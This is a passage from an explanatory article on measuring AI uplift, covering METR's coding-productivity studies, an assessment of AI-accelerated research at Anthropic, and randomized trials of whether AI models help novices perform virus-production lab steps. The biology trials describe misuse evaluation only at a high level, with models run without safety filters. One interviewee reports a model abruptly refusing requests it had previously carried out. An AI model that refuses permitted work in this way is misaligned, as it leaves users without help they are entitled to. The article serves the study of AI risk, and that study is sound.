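Higher pay and shorter experiments might persuade more developers to work without AI. METR has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none, so that nobody could withhold particular tasks, but even more developers might then refuse to join.

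A third option is to let everyone use AI and randomize which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Each used either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

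The design removes the main reason to refuse and stops participants from choosing the task. But it measures uplift relative to an older model, so it cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI. A single task is also a narrow basis for general conclusions. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), a Harvard study found that developers' merge rates barely changed when a US export-control order cut off Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks.

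### Three measures of uplift

Withheld tasks are part of a broader problem, which is that people with AI choose different work. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day and divides the time equally between documents and pull requests. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents:

| | Hours each, without AI | Done per day, without AI | Hours each, with AI | Done per day, with AI |
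|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 4 | ½ | 8 |

Uplift here is a ratio of times, so cutting eight hours to six is an uplift of 33%, not 25%. The engineer's gain depends on which day's work one uses to measure it:

- **Old tasks:** the four documents and four pull requests of a day without AI take 8 hours without it and 6 with it. The uplift is 8 ÷ 6, or 33%.
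- **New tasks:** the four documents and eight pull requests of a day with AI would take 12 hours without it and take 8 with it. The uplift is 12 ÷ 8, or 50%.
- **Value:** suppose a day's work is worth √(documents × pull requests). Its value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, an uplift of 41%.

The order holds because the engineer can choose the mix of tasks. With AI, the engineer could keep the old mix and do a third more of everything, which would raise value by 33%. The engineer would switch to another mix only if it were worth at least as much, so the uplift in value is at least 33%.

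Reversing the argument gives the upper limit. Without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new mix in eight hours, but preferred four of each. The old day was therefore worth at least two thirds as much as the new one, so the uplift in value cannot exceed 50%. Economists use the same argument to put limits on the true change in the cost of living when prices change and shoppers switch to cheaper goods.

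The gap between the measures widens as AI gets better at some tasks than at others. If a pull request took five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three figures would be 67%, 124% and 200%. In the extreme case, people take on work they would never have done without AI, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give the example of personal apps that one of them builds, each of which would once have taken months and now takes minutes. He had not been building apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

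To prove the ordering, Cunningham and Whitfill assume that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. They also assume that people choose their tasks well, which requires knowing how much AI helps with each task, and the developers in METR's first trial did not know this.

Suppose AI makes pull requests take 19% longer, but the engineer believes it speeds them up and so spends six hours a day on them instead of four. The old tasks now take 8.76 hours instead of 8, an uplift of −9%. The uplift on the new tasks is −12%, and the value of the day's work falls by 21%. The order has reversed, and value has fallen by more than either measure of time suggests.

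### Surveys and transcripts

Surveys need no control group, and researchers can use them to ask about value directly. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median reported gains were between 1.4 and 2 times. We would expect speed to rise more than value if people had moved towards tasks that AI makes faster.

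The levels of the reported gains are harder to believe, partly because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

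In the first trial, developers believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when the true figure was 1.19, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the survey answers by the same factor would reduce a threefold speed-up to a twofold one, but nobody has shown that the error stays the same across tools or people. A trial that could show this would need the control group that METR is losing.

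Records of people's work with AI don't rely on their memory. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It estimated each person's working time from when they typed messages, then used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results without AI. The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the estimated working time, depending on the person.

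METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to do with AI, some of which they would otherwise have skipped. In one sample of eight pull requests, the work they would have skipped accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI. A gain on part of the day is also smaller when averaged over the whole day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and spends the other four in meetings has a total uplift of 2.5 times, since the day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of 8.

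The weakest part of the method is the counterfactual, which the model estimates. METR checked the model's estimates against only 34 human ones. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and most were too high.

### AI research at Anthropic

The effect of AI on AI research matters a great deal for how fast the technology will advance, but nobody has measured it against a control group. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merged per day implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026), although others at METR disagreed. Anthropic has also surveyed its staff, but METR (2026) judged the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

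A small METR team then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

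The first estimate compares recent progress with an earlier trend, so it assumes that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. The second estimate is harder because other things may also have changed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It could not use difference-in-differences to test the other explanations, because rival laboratories also use AI in their research and cannot serve as an untreated group.

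The estimated pace is also sensitive to the kind of choices that worried Leamer. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers cannot check it. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but it acknowledges that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anyone who accepts the 80% figure is therefore mostly trusting METR's judgement.

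Doubling a company's progress also requires AI to speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two, because progress depends on computing power as well as labour, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, first estimates that software improvements must be arriving two to three times as fast for progress to double. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas raises it to perhaps ten times.

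Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times. The agreement between this figure and the estimate of ten offers limited reassurance, because the estimate of ten depends on a chain of assumptions and the staff's figure is self-reported. In METR's first trial, self-reports of this kind were wrong even about whether AI sped developers up or slowed them down.

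## Randomized trials of whether AI helps people misuse biology

Many developers now refuse to work without AI, but people with no laboratory experience will still work without it if a trial pays them and controls their computers. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do the kind of laboratory work a bioterrorist would need to do. AI models had begun to outscore most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but nobody knew how much the models would help an untrained person in an actual laboratory.

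### Active Site's trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who worked in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Their five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials, and nobody taught them the techniques. The participants were randomly assigned, 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off.

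Active Site registered in advance that its main outcome would be whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The assessors received coded samples from both groups, mixed, so they didn't know who had used AI. The main analysis kept all participants in their assigned groups, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. The team lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial, but before the analysts knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the change to favour a particular result.

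Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results for single tasks were more favourable to AI:

| Task | Success, internet only | Success, internet and AI | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preparatory) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
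| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The best evidence of uplift is in cell culture. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would arise about 6% of the time (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 80% with AI against 62.5% without. But AI may have affected who kept coming, so the two groups may not be comparable. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

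### What the trial could have detected

How far the lack of a significant difference counts against uplift depends on the trial's power. Suppose that 6.6% of novices succeed without AI and 20% with it, and that each group has 76 people. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.64 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.49 in total. With a standard error of 5.4 points, that is about 13.4 points, the gap between 6.6% and 20%. AI therefore had to triple the completion rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. Detecting a doubling with the same probability would have taken about 250 people per group.

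Active Site planned for 90% power, but its pilot work led it to expect completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. It assumed that 58.5% of the internet-only group would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production. The actual rates were 18.4% and 11.8%.

The confidence interval is more useful than the label "not significant". The estimated effect of AI on completing the core tasks is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. AI might have doubled the completion rate or lowered it. But the interval excludes a gain of 15 points, so the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make a large share of novices competent at building viruses within eight weeks.

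### The pooled estimate

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the one for the main result by coincidence.

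A post-hoc estimate deserves less weight than a planned one because it is more open to the selective reporting Leamer criticized. This risk is smaller here than for most post-hoc estimates because the team chose among four models by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting, and the other three gave similar pooled estimates.

A bigger concern is that the pooling assumes AI helps to a similar degree with every task. The model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, even though fewer people in the AI group completed them. Only nine people completed all three, which is too few to tell much, so the model also uses results from the single tasks, including pipetting and cell culture, where many people succeeded. But the participants' chat records suggest that AI helped more with some tasks than others, since it gave them usable instructions for cell culture but often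 gave wrong answers about cloning. The figure of 1.42 is a reasonable guess for planning the next trial, but weak evidence that AI helps with the whole sequence.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a single early lead is counted many times. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

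### What experts had predicted

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% would with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, with medians of 8% and 16%, but the groups were too small to establish that they differ in accuracy.

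The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but it is less certain that they overestimated how much AI multiplies success. They predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, which is a factor of 2.25 and lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The same rise is a gain of 15 percentage points, which lies well outside the trial's interval for the difference. People who disagree about whether the trial refuted the experts may be looking at different measures, some at the ratio and others at the difference.

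Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After 65 of the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine raised their estimates, and 30 left them unchanged. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

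The median forecast for an actual repeat of the trial with 2026 models was a 7% success rate with AI. A trial of the same size would be too small to detect a difference between 7% and 5%, so if the forecasters are right, a repeat would again find no significant effect.

### Written answers and laboratory work

Trials that ask for written answers have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices hard biology questions and computer-based design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who worked without it on three of the four question sets with expert scores.

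The design is less rigorous than Active Site's. Ten participants answered the written questions, alternating between AI and no AI by a fixed rule instead of at random. Another 47 worked on the coding and design problems, and most of them did only one. Some participants found a few of the questions online. These weaknesses seem unlikely to produce a fourfold difference.

A better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. In many cases the AI models scored higher on their own than novices did with their help. A novice can do well on such a test by copying the model's answer without learning anything, so the result is better evidence of what the model can answer than of what the novice can do. At the bench, the novice has to recognise a bad answer, handle the equipment and notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as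 more helpful than any single AI model.

This is a problem of construct validity. Zhang and colleagues tested fairly directly whether AI gives novices access to expert knowledge. Active Site's tasks are a much closer test of whether AI lets novices make a virus, but they are still incomplete. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants practised separate steps without joining them into one project.

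Even written tests did not show clear uplift in 2024. RAND, a research institute, had teams plan hypothetical biological attacks, and found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. Its participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students with a version of GPT-4 that had fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was significant. These results are now of historical interest because the models tested are long out of date.

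More recent trials by developers have found that AI helps experts too. According to the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), PhD-level biologists planning how to reconstruct a virus scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. In one such comparison in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), experts with AI earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% without it, a significant difference. Graders still judged none of the plans fully workable. Because these trials scored written plans, the doubt about construct validity applies here too, but less strongly, since experts are better able to spot a wrong answer and carry out a right one.

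Trials with experts also affect how reassuring Active Site's result should be. People with some training may need help with only one or two steps, so AI could make them dangerous well before it makes novices dangerous. But there are far more novices. It is unclear which group matters more, and a trial of one is poor evidence about the other.

### What can go wrong in a misuse trial

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance, many of them in biology. Several of the problems they describe would tend to make AI look safer than it is.

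The most basic limitation of these trials is that researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and persistence differ from an attacker's. Active Site paid its participants by the hour with a bonus for finishing the trial, which is a weak substitute for an attacker's determination. But determination might raise success without AI as much as with it, so more determined participants could show either more or less uplift.

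Members of the control group may also use AI. One interviewee expected this cheating to be much more common than in drug trials, where patients can seldom get the drug on their own. Suppose AI raises success from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate rises to 25%, and the measured gain shrinks from 20 points to 15. Active Site blocked AI tools on its laptops and network, and only four of the 76 controls later admitted to occasional use. Leaving those four out did not change the study's conclusions.

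AI models can change during a trial, sometimes without notice. One interviewee saw a model start to refuse requests it had previously carried out. If a change reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing set of tools. In Active Site's trial, participants got GPT-5 in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last, so the result is mostly about older models.

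Users also change. A trial measures what people can do with a model now, but a company deciding whether to release it needs to know what they will do with it after a year or two of practice. Active Site gave all participants four hours of AI training before randomly assigning them to groups, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. People who used AI more did not succeed more often at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that practice is useless, because the trial did not randomize how much people used AI, and those who were struggling may have asked it for more help.

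Developers' reports on their own trials can also lack detail. One interviewee complained that from published model reports "it's often very difficult to know what was actually done", including whether people had a day or a week. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, explicitly excludes trials of this kind, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Yet uplift found in Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, according to Zhang and colleagues.

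### False alarms and false reassurance

*Principles and Guidelines* proposes requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. It argues that false positives are a serious danger because early studies set precedents and researchers in a young field have many ways to analyse their data.

A stricter threshold makes a study more likely to miss a real effect. With Active Site's numbers, the chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 20% would fall from 80% to about 46% at a one-sided threshold of 0.005. That may be acceptable for a claim about office productivity, where waiting for a second study does only modest harm. In biosecurity, missing a real effect could do far more harm than a false alarm.

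If overlooking dangerous uplift is ten times as bad as imposing unnecessary safeguards, the safeguards are worth imposing once the probability of dangerous uplift exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. Evidence far too weak to establish a scientific finding could therefore justify them. The ratio of ten is invented, and people who think safeguards do a lot of harm to legitimate research would choose a lower one.

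The dispute is easier to resolve once we recognize that the threshold for acting need not be the threshold for announcing a discovery. Under the guidelines, researchers should report effect sizes and intervals, and say before the analysis how large an effect would matter in practice. A safety official could then treat a trial as reassuring only if its interval excludes an effect of that size. By this test, Active Site's result is reassuring to an official worried about a rise of 10 percentage points in completion, but not to one worried about a rise of 5.

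Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, doubt that significance tests should be used in such trials at all. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they gave ten employees without laboratory experience a three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in favour of the ChatGPT group would occur about 26% of the time. With one success in the control group, the result would have been significant only if all five people with ChatGPT had finished.

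Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and circumstances vary too much for formal testing, and that researchers should instead record in detail how novices use AI and where they go wrong. Their observations support part of this argument. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A success rate would not have revealed this error, which suggests why AI might fail novices and where developers could add a safeguard.

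But description cannot replace a control group, because an observer who watches AI confuse or help someone doesn't see how that person would have done without it. The pilot's comparison is also hard to interpret, because staff helped participants in both groups when they got stuck. The argument that regulators don't currently need a yes-or-no answer is even weaker, because companies have to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

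### Timing and cost

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, argues in an essay for METR that skilled staff are scarcer than money. He estimates that two leading sets of biology test questions cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. Adding participants would probably cost more, but the power calculation suggests that this is what the next trial needs most.

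Extra money can't easily make these trials faster. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site's participants were working. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the predictions of quicker written tests, so that companies can rely on those tests for the releases in between. Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop.

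The proposal assumes that a company can correct a mistake after release. If a trial finds dangerous uplift three months later, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the filters. It can't do this for a model whose weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) it has published, so the evidence on such a model has to come before release.
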